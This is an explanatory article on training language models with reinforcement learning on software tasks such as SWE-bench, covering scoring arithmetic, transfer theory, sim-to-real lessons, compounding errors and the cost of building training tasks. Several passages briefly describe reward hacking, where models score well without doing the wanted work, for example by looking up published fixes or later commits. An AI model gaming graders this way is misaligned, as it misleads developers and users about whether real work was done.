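# Training language models for real research and engineering work: why realistic tasks are hard to make and how far training on substitutes carries over

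## How models are trained on tasks, and what "out of distribution" means

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing and code, and later on tasks. For each task, they give the model an instruction and some tools, let it work, score the result with a program, and adjust the model to make whatever scored well more likely. AI companies now rely on this later training for models that repair software, operate websites and carry out parts of research projects. Their customers then give the models work that nobody prepared for a machine and that usually only people can judge. Researchers call a task "out of distribution" when it differs from the training tasks. The term is of little use unless we say how the task differs and by how much, which requires knowing what a training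 task consists of.

### A bug as a training task

In an invented example, an open-source Python library writes tables into spreadsheet files, but every date comes out one day early on computers set to a time zone west of Greenwich. A user files a report (called an "issue" on the code-hosting site GitHub) with the version number, a few lines of code that reproduce the bug, and the expected output. A volunteer changes a dozen lines and adds two tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. The maintainers merge the change.

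In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned such episodes into thousands of tasks. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base, from 12 popular Python repositories. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files. They then ran the new tests before and after each fix and kept only the candidates that installed and had at least one test go from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The average issue is 195 words long, the average code base has 438,000 lines, and the average human fix adds or removes about 33 lines.

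Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, define a task as an instruction plus a grader. They define an environment as the actions the model can take, together with whatever determines their effects. For the spreadsheet bug, the instruction is the user's report, and the environment is the repository frozen at the commit just before the fix, with its dependencies installed. A program called the harness passes the model's commands to the environment and returns their output. The model lists the files, opens a few, edits one, perhaps runs the existing tests, and stops. One attempt, from instruction to score, is called a rollout.

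The grader applies the model's patch and runs two lists of tests. The tests on the first list, FAIL_TO_PASS, failed before the human fix and must now pass. In this example, they are the volunteer's two tests. The second list, PASS_TO_PASS, checks that what already worked still works, and its median length in SWE-bench is 51 tests. The attempt scores 1 if every test on both lists passes and 0 otherwise, so a partial repair scores the same as no repair. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) sets out this rule in full.

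SWE-bench began as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, but developers can also train models on tasks built the same way. Researchers have since extended the format to other programming languages, issues that include images, and requests for new features (*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, 2026). For the best-known variant, SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 professional developers check the tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests, and kept 500 (*UTBoost*, 2025).

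### The stages of training

Scored attempts are the last stage of training, and the spreadsheet bug could appear in a different form at each stage. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a general corpus, where the library's source file is one document among very many. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that developers typically pre-train on stretches of text 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long, and that the corpora contain almost no records of models using tools.

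Mid-training continues the same prediction on longer and more carefully chosen material. Singhal and colleagues built a recipe at NVIDIA that uses stretches of 256,000 tokens. About 41% of the material consists of issues and pull requests laid out with the surrounding code, so the date report, the file tree and the volunteer's change would form a single document. Whole repositories make up another 20%, and recorded sessions of models working with tools make up only 10%. In an early experiment, most of the benefit came from these sessions. After identical fine-tuning, a model scored 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified without mid-training, 60.5% with mid-training that left the sessions out, and 63.5% with the full blend.

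Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded examples of good work, so what the model learns depends on what the recordings include. Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a model on issues paired with finished patches, which left out the searching that led to each patch. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) instead describes recording whole sessions through a harness, including edits, tool calls and test results, so that the model would learn the cycle of editing, running and testing.

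In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from a recording, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. Barber and Denain conclude that SFT can use a single good session even when nobody has a reliable grader, whereas RL needs several attempts at the same task with different scores. The boundaries between training stages are a matter of convention. For example, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), which covers the coding model behind Cursor's code editor, counts a short round of SFT as part of continued pre-training.

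### How scores change the model

The need for different scores follows from the arithmetic of the update. The most widely copied version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The trainer has the model attempt one task G times and collects the scores R_1 to R_G. It then gives each rollout an "advantage", its score relative to the rest of the group:

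A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose that three of eight attempts at the spreadsheet bug pass. The mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. The update makes the tokens of the passing rollouts more likely and those of the failing rollouts less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. When the score arrives only at the end, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the model opened six irrelevant files before it found the fault in a passing rollout, training reinforces opening those files as well as making the repair. Only comparison over many rollouts separates the useful steps from the irrelevant ones.

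Now suppose that all eight rollouts fail. Every score is 0 and the mean is 0, so each numerator is 0 − 0. If all eight pass, each numerator is 1 − 1. The denominator is also zero in both cases, which is why *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to it. The advantage is then exactly zero for every rollout, so the eight attempts contribute nothing to the update.

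Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general result for pass-or-fail scores. If k of G attempts pass, the update on that task is the contrast between passing and failing attempts multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G, which is the standard deviation of the group's scores. With eight attempts, the multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single success, and 0 for a unanimous group, where all attempts pass or all fail. The probability of a unanimous group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of success on one attempt. A task that the model solves one time in twenty therefore produces no update in about 66% of groups of eight, but in only about 4% of groups of 64. On a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight.

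One of several remedies, introduced in *DAPO* (2025), is to discard unanimous groups and keep drawing tasks until the batch is full. This saves computation, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it biases training toward a narrow band of tasks of medium difficulty. If so, the model learns from a narrower distribution of tasks than its developers collected.

The Cursor team still compares each attempt with the others in its group, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their reward includes small terms for qualities such as length and style, which can differ between equally correct attempts. If four of eight correct attempts scored 1.00 and the other four scored 0.99, dividing their differences from the mean by the standard deviation of 0.005 would give advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the attempts had failed outright.

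### The same bug at work

An engineer at a company that uses the spreadsheet library would encounter the bug in a different form. The table compares the two forms, using invented details for both.

| Respect | As a training task | As it reaches the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Content | One fault in one open-source library | The same fault, somewhere beneath a billing system |
| Tools and harness | A file viewer, an editor and a command line | The company's ticket system, production logs, private packages and release process |
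| Other people | None | A colleague in billing who once added a day by hand to correct the dates; a reviewer |
| Horizon | One sitting, which ends with a patch | Several days: diagnosis, repair, review, release, corrected invoices |
| Completeness of the instruction | Version, steps to reproduce, expected output | "Invoice dates are wrong again for some US customers" |
| Standard of judgement | The listed tests pass | Billing trusts the dates, and the team is willing to maintain the code |
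| Cost of mistakes | The trainer deletes the environment and starts another | Customers receive wrong invoices |

Measurements exist for several of these rows. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the problem statements of SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, with prompts that developers had typed to coding agents. It found that 88% of the real prompts gave the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. The prompts came from a collection of almost 18,000 working sessions that *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered from open-source developers. Users in those sessions corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns.

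Developers can make vague requests because they are there to correct the agent. *SWE-Together* (2026) points out that most benchmarks remove the developer and keep the request fixed from start to finish. A test that only shortened the instructions, and gave the agent nobody to consult, would therefore be harder than real work in one way. The selection behind SWE-bench Verified has the opposite effect because it favors clear descriptions, which make the grading fairer but the tasks less like everyday work.

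The Cursor team compared public benchmarks with tasks taken from its own engineers' sessions. The median change in Cursor's tasks was 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual counterpart. The median description was 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks. One Cursor task is described only by a terse complaint that a job reports failure after its retries have succeeded, with a pointer to the logs. The logs are full of unrelated warnings, and the cause is a fault in the tool that compiles the code. Cursor's tasks come from a single company that sells a coding product, and other firms' work may look different, but the contrast is too large for that alone to explain.

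Changing the harness alone can change a model's score. The Cursor team ran Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual in its own harness and got 65.1%, compared with the 73.0% reported by the model's developer. GLM-5 scored about six points lower than reported on the same benchmark and about three points higher on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Other settings may also have differed, so the harness may not explain the whole change. *SWE-rebench* (2025) notes that developers often tune their harnesses on parts of SWE-bench, which is another reason to expect such differences. Cursor responds by training inside a copy of the harness its customers use, which reduces the difference in the second row of the table but leaves most of the others unchanged.

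The difference in the last row is the hardest to remove, because this kind of training depends on failures doing little harm. Cursor runs each training environment in its own virtual machine, with controlled internet access and the means to save and restore its state. Li and colleagues say the reason to build environments is that real situations cannot be replayed and mistakes in them are expensive. A model that has made thousands of harmless attempts at fixing bugs has had no reason to learn which commands require caution, unless its developers made the grader penalize them.

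### Two gaps

A model can look worse at work than in training for two quite different reasons, and a short identity separates them. Let P be the training tasks and Q the real ones. Let R be the grader's score for an attempt, and V its true value: 1 if the people who wanted the work would accept it, 0 if not. Write E_P[R] for the average score on training tasks, and likewise for the other averages. Then

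E_P[R] − E_Q[V] = (E_P[R] − E_Q[R]) + E_Q[R − V]

This equation holds for any values because E_Q[R] is subtracted once and added once. The first term, the generalisation gap, is the difference in average score when the same scoring method is applied to other tasks. The second term, the grading gap, is the difference when people judge the same tasks instead of the grader.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model passes the tests on 80% of tasks like those it was trained on and on 60% of real tasks, and that people accept its work on 35% of the real tasks. The total shortfall is 45 points, of which 20 are the generalisation gap (80% to 60%) and 25 are the grading gap (60% to 35%). More varied training tasks might reduce the generalisation gap but would do little for the grading gap, which calls for better graders. Training harder against the existing grader could even widen the grading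 gap, since a model may learn to score well without doing what was wanted (reward hacking).

The grading gap is the share of tasks where the work passes the tests but people reject it, minus the share where the work fails the tests but people accept it. A patch for the spreadsheet bug might pass every test but conflict with the billing department's workaround, so that invoices now come out a day late. Another patch might fix the underlying fault but fail because a test checks for a particular error message. If 5% of the real tasks end in work that fails the tests but is accepted, then 30% must end in work that passes but is rejected, to give the 25-point gap above.

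Many published "gaps" measure only one of the two terms, or something related to it. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained models in one simulated environment and tested them in others, each with its own automatic check of success, so its results concern only the first term. *SWE-ABS* (2026) kept the tasks of SWE-bench Verified but strengthened the tests, and leading agents lost roughly 11 to 17 points; one fell from 77.4% to 65.4%. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests instead of only the selected ones and found that 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. The last two results concern grading, but they use stricter tests in place of human judgment, and they come from benchmark tasks, so they are closer to E_P[R − V] than to E_Q[R − V].

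The distinction matters because the total can also be split into E_P[R − V] + (E_P[V] − E_Q[V]). If people would accept the model's work on 70% of the training-like tasks, the same 45 points divide into 10 for grading and 35 for the change of tasks. So a generalisation gap from one paper and a grading gap from another won't necessarily add up to the shortfall at work.

A generalisation gap also doesn't show that training failed to transfer. Real tasks may simply be harder, for people as well as for models. Suppose the model in the example passed 40% of training-like tasks and 45% of real ones before RL training, and 80% and 60% afterwards. The gap grew from −5 to 20 points, but the model also improved by 15 points on real tasks. That 15-point gain is the transfer, and measuring it requires scores on real tasks from both before and after training.

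### Three degrees of novelty

How far Q is from P is a separate question from how Q is scored. The smallest shift is a new task in a known environment, such as another bug in the spreadsheet library, with the same tools and the same kind of tests. A new environment is a larger shift because the tools, the states and the effects of actions are unfamiliar, as when a model trained on Python repositories has to find a setting in a web-based accounting system. The largest shift is to a new kind of work, where a different sort of result counts as finished.

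Liu and colleagues define the first two formally. In-domain evaluation splits each environment's tasks into training and test sets, while cross-domain evaluation keeps whole environments out of training. They note that much of the evidence for "RL generalization" is in-domain, and in their preliminary experiments scores in unseen environments fell while in-domain scores rose. The distinction between the two is not sharp. Their informal example of an in-domain change is shopping on eBay after training on Amazon, which many people would call a new environment. The fine-tuning experiment of Jimenez and colleagues also falls in between. They took their training data from 37 repositories that are not in the benchmark, so the test code was unfamiliar but the task format was familiar.

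The third degree lies outside both definitions. Suppose the wrong invoices lead the engineer's manager to ask whether the company should keep using the spreadsheet library. A useful answer would draw on what the model learnt from fixing the library's bugs, but there is no patch and there are no tests to run. Another model could score the answer against a rubric, but that would be a different R from the one used in training, and the first term of the identity compares scores only when R stays the same. Unless somebody devises a grader that fits both kinds of work, researchers can measure only the total shortfall, and can't tell how much of it comes from the unfamiliar task and how much from the different grader.

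## What theory and earlier reinforcement learning predict about transfer

Long before anyone trained language models as agents, researchers studied how much a learner's performance drops when it moves from one distribution of tasks to another. Some proved limits on the drop, and others measured it in video games and on robots, where an experimenter can generate thousands of training situations and hold out others for testing.

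### A limit on error in a new domain

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on the email of its current users and then gives it to a new user. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly such a filter could do. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule that fixes the right answer for each input. Training data come from a source domain S, and the predictor then has to work in a target domain T. For any predictor h in the class H from which the learning method chooses, and leaving sampling error aside,

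ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the predictor's error rates in the target and the source. Any two predictors in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and the divergence d is twice the largest difference between those fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target error rates of h*, the predictor with the lowest combined error.

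On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds that on the source by at most ½d, and on the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates proves the bound.

For the spreadsheet bug, the source error is the share of training-like tasks that the model fails. The divergence reflects differences between the two domains, such as a full bug report versus a one-line complaint about invoices, if they could affect some predictor's output. λ is large when the two domains reward incompatible behavior. If the training tests reward the smallest patch that passes, but the company also wants the billing workaround removed, no single way of working does well on both, so the grading gap enters the bound through λ.

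Nobody can use this theorem to calculate a useful number for a large language model. It covers yes-or-no classification of independent inputs, whereas a coding agent takes a series of actions that change what it sees next. Estimating the divergence from samples also adds a term that grows with the VC dimension of H, a measure of its flexibility. If that dimension were one billion, to take an illustrative figure, the extra term would stay above 1, the maximum possible error rate, until somebody had collected about 900 billion tasks from each domain.

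A flexible class also makes the divergence large. *RealSWE* reported that 88% of real prompts and 7% of benchmark problems were bare problem statements. If H contains two predictors that disagree on exactly those inputs, half the divergence is at least 0.88 − 0.07 = 0.81. The bound then cannot rule out failure on 81% of real tasks, even for a model that never fails in training. This is a ceiling on failure, so actual transfer may be much better. Finally, calculating λ requires knowing the right answers on the target tasks, which developers usually lack.

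### How many levels a game-playing agent needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured transfer directly with *CoinRun*, a video game built for the study. A character runs from left to right past obstacles to collect a coin. A program generates each level from a random seed, so the supply is practically unlimited. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a stream of levels that never repeated. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps before it faced new levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions, for two neural network designs.

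| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels | Simpler network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.0 |

The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels before its score on new levels came within two points of its training score. In a second game, where the agent had to navigate random mazes, it scored 68% on new mazes after training on 1,000 levels and 87% after training on 16,000. The gap between its training and new-maze scores closed only at around 128,000 levels.

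These losses occurred even though the same program generated the training and test levels. The divergence in the bound above is therefore zero, and the whole gap comes from training on too few levels. In the terms of the previous section, a new level is a new task in a known environment.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment on Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. In almost every game, agents overfitted badly to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and unseen ones. Larger networks learned faster and generalised better. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels themselves. The researchers attribute this to the mixture of easy and hard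 levels, which acts as a curriculum once the agent starts to carry skills from one level to another.

One of their variations shows how misleading a training score can be. They gave the agents the same levels in the same order every time, and each success led to the next level. The agents mastered the first several levels in most games and appeared to be making progress. Shuffling the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

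The counts don't apply directly to software, because a CoinRun level and a GitHub issue aren't comparable, and one repository contains far more variety than one level of a platform game. But SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks come from only 12 repositories, and a developer who trained on such a set would have reason to ask whether the number of tasks or the number of repositories matters more.

### Optimal in training, poor in a new case

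Training on more levels helps because it reduces an agent's uncertainty about the next one. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that the remaining uncertainty should also change how the agent behaves, and that standard RL does not account for it.

They imagine a robot that feeds otters and has to find their enclosure in each zoo. It can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which works whenever it interprets the map correctly. Training favors the map because the robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly. If it then misreads one in five maps in new zoos, it finds the otters in 80% of them, compared with 95% if it had looked through the windows.

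In the formal version, M is an environment and D the evidence from training. Many environments are consistent with D, and the agent can't tell which of them it has entered. If its prior beliefs are sound, the expected score of a policy π in a new case is

E[J_M(π)], averaged over M drawn from P(M | D)

where J_M(π) is the policy's score in M. Standard RL instead looks for a policy that is optimal in one environment, the one made up of the training cases. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily worse in new cases than the policy with the best average. The best policy may even choose actions that are second-best in every candidate environment, as looking through windows is in every zoo whose map the robot could have learned to read. It usually needs memory too, because what happens during an attempt is evidence about which environment this is.

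One experiment tested this with an image-labelling game in which the agent loses a point for every wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. An agent trained by a standard method kept giving the same wrong answer. A version that eliminated failed guesses did equally well in training but much better on new images. Suppose the first guess is right for 80% of new images, the second is right for the rest, and the game stops after ten guesses. An agent that repeats its first guess then loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average, while one that eliminates failed guesses loses 0.2.

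A coding agent can face the same choice. In familiar repositories, it may do best by going straight to the file that usually handles dates. If attempts that search first sometimes run out of time, training will reinforce skipping the search, and the agent will then be less likely to search in a code base with a different layout.

Ghosh and colleagues also propose a partial remedy that trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalizes disagreement between them. With 200 training levels, it beat a standard method in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, the standard method's score on new mazes fell during training to below the untrained policy's. The remedy avoided this decline, but Ghosh and colleagues describe it as a crude approximation that may be hard to scale up.

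### From simulators to real robots

In robotics, the environment itself changes between training and use. Trial and error on a physical robot is slow and can break things, so researchers train in simulators, which leave out effects such as slack in the gears, wear, and the bending of soft objects. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance on real robots the sim-to-real gap.

One response is to vary the simulator rather than make it accurate. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table from simulated camera images. For each image they randomized the positions and textures of the objects, the surroundings, the lights, and the camera's position and angle, and they added up to ten distracting objects. The textures were plain colors, gradients and checkerboard patterns that were not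 meant to look realistic. They reasoned that if the simulator varies enough, the real world may look to the network like one more variation.

On real images the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot that used its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials. Ordinary planning software moved the arm, so the trials tested perception and not a learned way of acting. Accuracy depended on variety in the training images. It fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures, and when the training images had no distracting objects, the error on real scenes that contained them rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Realism also mattered in *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023), where richer, high-quality textures worked much better than generated patterns for locating a cube.

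In terms of the bound, randomization widens the source distribution until it covers the target. λ stays small because the correct answer, the cube's position, does not depend on the cube's texture.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which the method also works for a policy that acts. The real world must be among the simulated variations, the policy must have memory to work out which variation it is in, and it must be able to get from any state to any other in a limited time. The total loss compared with the best possible policy then grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, or more slowly. A task 100 times as long therefore has at most about 10 times the total loss, so the loss per step shrinks. Without the third condition, the total loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task, which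 is the fastest it can grow. Real work often violates that condition because some actions, such as sending an invoice, can't be undone.

The first condition is hard to meet when many things vary. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) notes that the chance of drawing a simulator close to reality shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters. If ten settings each have to land in the right tenth of their range, only one draw in ten billion will be close enough. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), widening the ranges produced tasks with no solution, such as a peg too large for its hole. A policy for opening a drawer learned only when the cabinet's position varied by about 2 cm, but the real setting required at least 10 cm. Even when learning succeeds, a policy made safe across very different conditions can be overcautious in ordinary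 ones, losing speed and precision, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026).

A policy can break a safety limit in the real world however closely its training simulators match reality. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case where this happens because the simulators slightly underestimate how unsafe the higher-reward action is. Average results can also hide unreliable performance. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) tested five separately trained policies on a real robot and found that performance varied unpredictably between policies trained with uniform randomization.

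Liu and colleagues apply a version of the technique to language agents by adding irrelevant details to the text an agent observes. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that office work also has a sim-to-real gap.

### How errors compound over long tasks

Even a small loss of accuracy per step matters if the task is long. If a model gets each step right with probability p, steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and at 97%, only 5% of the time. This two-point drop might barely show up in a test of single steps, but it removes almost nine-tenths of the successes on the full task.

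The same formula gives the length at which success falls to one half, ln(0.5)/ln(p). This is about 23 steps at 97% per-step accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. They present both assumptions as simplifications.

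If errors at different steps aren't independent, the success rate can be higher or lower than it would be if they were. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of all tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but its success rate over 100 steps is (1 + 0.98^100)/2, or 57%, instead of the 37% it would be with independent errors, because the errors are concentrated in half of the tasks.

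One mistake can also lead to more. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that imitates an expert and errs at a rate ε in situations the expert meets. A mistake may put the learner in a situation the expert never got into, so it has no example to follow. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to others. Their remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and train on those answers as well. The expected number of mistakes beyond the expert's own then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. RL also trains a model on situations it has reached by its own actions,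 so there is reason to expect that mistakes will compound less than after SFT on flawless recordings, at least in environments like those used for training.

Sinha and colleagues observed such a cascade in language models. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then changed the earlier answers shown to the model. By turn 100, accuracy had fallen even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as they inserted more wrong ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before they answer did not. The best reasoning model tested in 2025, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

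Fixing mistakes raises the success rate even more. If the model notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm, the rate of harmful errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. For the model that gets 97% of steps right, success rises from 5% to 74%. How many mistakes a model can fix depends partly on the environment. A model can learn from a failing test within seconds that a function is broken, but it can't learn from the repository that it has misunderstood what the billing department wanted.

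### What pre-training changes

The main reason to doubt that these results carry over to language models is that the game-playing agents learned from scratch, using only CoinRun's training levels. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of code, bug reports, manuals and discussion before RL starts, so an unfamiliar accounting system may be out of distribution for its RL tasks but not for its training as a whole. In the analysis of Ghosh and colleagues, this earlier training data is part of the evidence D, and it rules out many environments that a few hundred RL tasks would leave possible. Tobin and colleagues found a modest benefit of this kind. A network pretrained on real photographs became fairly accurate with only 5,000 simulated images, but its advantage over a network trained from scratch almost disappeared when simulated data was plentiful.

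Pre-training doesn't cover everything a model will meet at work. It includes few records of models using tools, as Singhal and colleagues noted, and it can't include a company's private systems. Later training may also damage the abilities a model gained from pre-training. When Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by RL in one environment, its performance held up in other environments that their mid-training had covered but dropped significantly in those it had not. They did not test whether broad pre-training gives the same protection. If it does, the choice of RL tasks may matter more for preserving what a model can already do than for teaching it unfamiliar work.

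## What builders of training tasks report: why real work is hard to turn into tasks

Outsiders rarely see the tasks that AI companies buy. Most of the start-ups that make them keep their products private and sell them under exclusive contracts, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a market report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Barber and Denain held calls with nine people, received written answers from nine more, and asked another four whether the results sounded right. The interviewees worked at environment start-ups, large AI companies, and "neolabs", which are newer developers such as Cursor. The write-up quotes them anonymously and seldom gives the number who held a given view. Several interviewees sell tasks for a living, so their accounts are better evidence about prices and daily difficulties than about whether expensive tasks produce better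 models.

### Prices, cheating and quality control

Several interviewees put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000. A complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Exclusive rights to a task multiply its price by four or five.

The environment may cost extra. Many office tasks need a working copy of a website or application. Kourabi and Patel estimate about $20,000 for a copy of a simple website, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as the messaging app Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. If each copy is used for 300 tasks, the Slack copy adds $1,000 per task and the simple website adds about $67. Coding environments often hold a single task, because freezing a repository is cheap.

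When Barber and Denain asked what makes a task good, interviewees consistently put resistance to reward hacking first. For example, a model might search the internet for a published solution or find the fix in later commits in the repository's history. One founder said preventing this takes many rounds of checking. Interviewees still ranked the problem first even though models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year.

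The main limit on output was quality control. One founder said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check. A neolab researcher worried about contractors secretly using a language model to do the work. Another researcher complained that many copies of websites are hastily written by AI and too buggy to use. These are individual complaints, so audits of published tasks give a better idea of how common the defects are.

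### How often the model has to succeed

Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because a model learns nothing from a task in RL when every attempt gets the same score. If a model solves a task with probability p, at least one of G attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G.

| Rollouts per task | Model solves the task 2% of the time | Model solves the task 0.2% of the time |
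|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 16 | 28% | 3.2% |
| 64 | 73% | 12% |
| 128 | 92% | 23% |

Recent work on coding agents has used each of the first three group sizes. *SWE-MeM* (2026) used 8 rollouts per task, *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) used 16, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 64. A 2% floor makes sense for a developer who can run 64 attempts per task, but with 8 attempts, the model would learn nothing from a task at that floor 85% of the time.

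Bay and Yearick's formula gives an update based on one success in 64 attempts a quarter of the weight it would give an even split. *Orchard* (2026) argues that groups with a lopsided mix of passes and failures also make the update noisy. Its remedy is to keep generating attempts until there are enough of both for a reasonably balanced group, or until a spending limit is reached. At a 0.2% pass rate, the first success takes 500 attempts on average.

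A pass rate of zero is ambiguous, since the task may be hard or impossible. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. Interviewees also wanted a range of difficulties, because some tasks that the model never solves at first become solvable during training. A developer might drop a task once the pass rate reaches around 70% and move on to harder ones. Before training, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* removed tasks that the model solved in all 16 trial attempts, and *SWE-Universe* (2026) removed tasks that were too hard or too easy.

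So the current model's ability partly determines which work becomes training material. The essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving the same research reproduction task to 12 models released over three years. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade. Partial credit could make some of these harder tasks usable earlier, but somebody would have to decide what counts as progress.

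### What one task costs in computing

Failed attempts cost as much to run as successful ones, which is the basis of a well-known argument for expensive tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, started from the price of output from the model Grok 4, $15 per million tokens. A company that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output at that price. They put the average rollout on the most advanced training tasks at about 100,000 tokens and, because lengths were growing fivefold a year, expected 500,000 within a year. With 64 rollouts per task, the cost of one training run would be

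500,000 × $15/1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task

If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. They argued that it would then make little sense to save money by buying a $100 task that teaches the model less. They predicted that AI companies would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The three wrote this for Mechanize, which sells such tasks, and the essay ends with an advertisement for jobs building them.

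Several of the assumptions need correcting. Erdil and colleagues took 64 rollouts from DeepSeek-R1, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 16 outputs per question. Using 16 would reduce the totals to $120 and $600. Sixty-four is still realistic, as *Nemotron-Cascade 2* shows.

The forecast of rollout length looks high compared with most published work. *Interlock* (2026) reports an average of about 84,000 tokens over 32,370 agent rollouts, with 95% of them below about 172,000. Coding sessions in *TrajLong* (2026) average about 83,000 tokens. Both averages are close to Mechanize's figure for 2025. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 700,000 tokens per rollout for Alibaba's flagship model on a benchmark of building whole repositories, but that figure counts text again each time the model rereads it, so it isn't comparable with the length of a transcript.

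The price of $15 has held up better. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) lists prices from $0.40 to $50 per million output tokens in October 2026. But most of what an agent processes is input, which costs less. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), input tokens outnumbered output tokens by more than 20 to 1 in every setting. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input was the main cost of coding agents even when providers charged less for text they had already stored.

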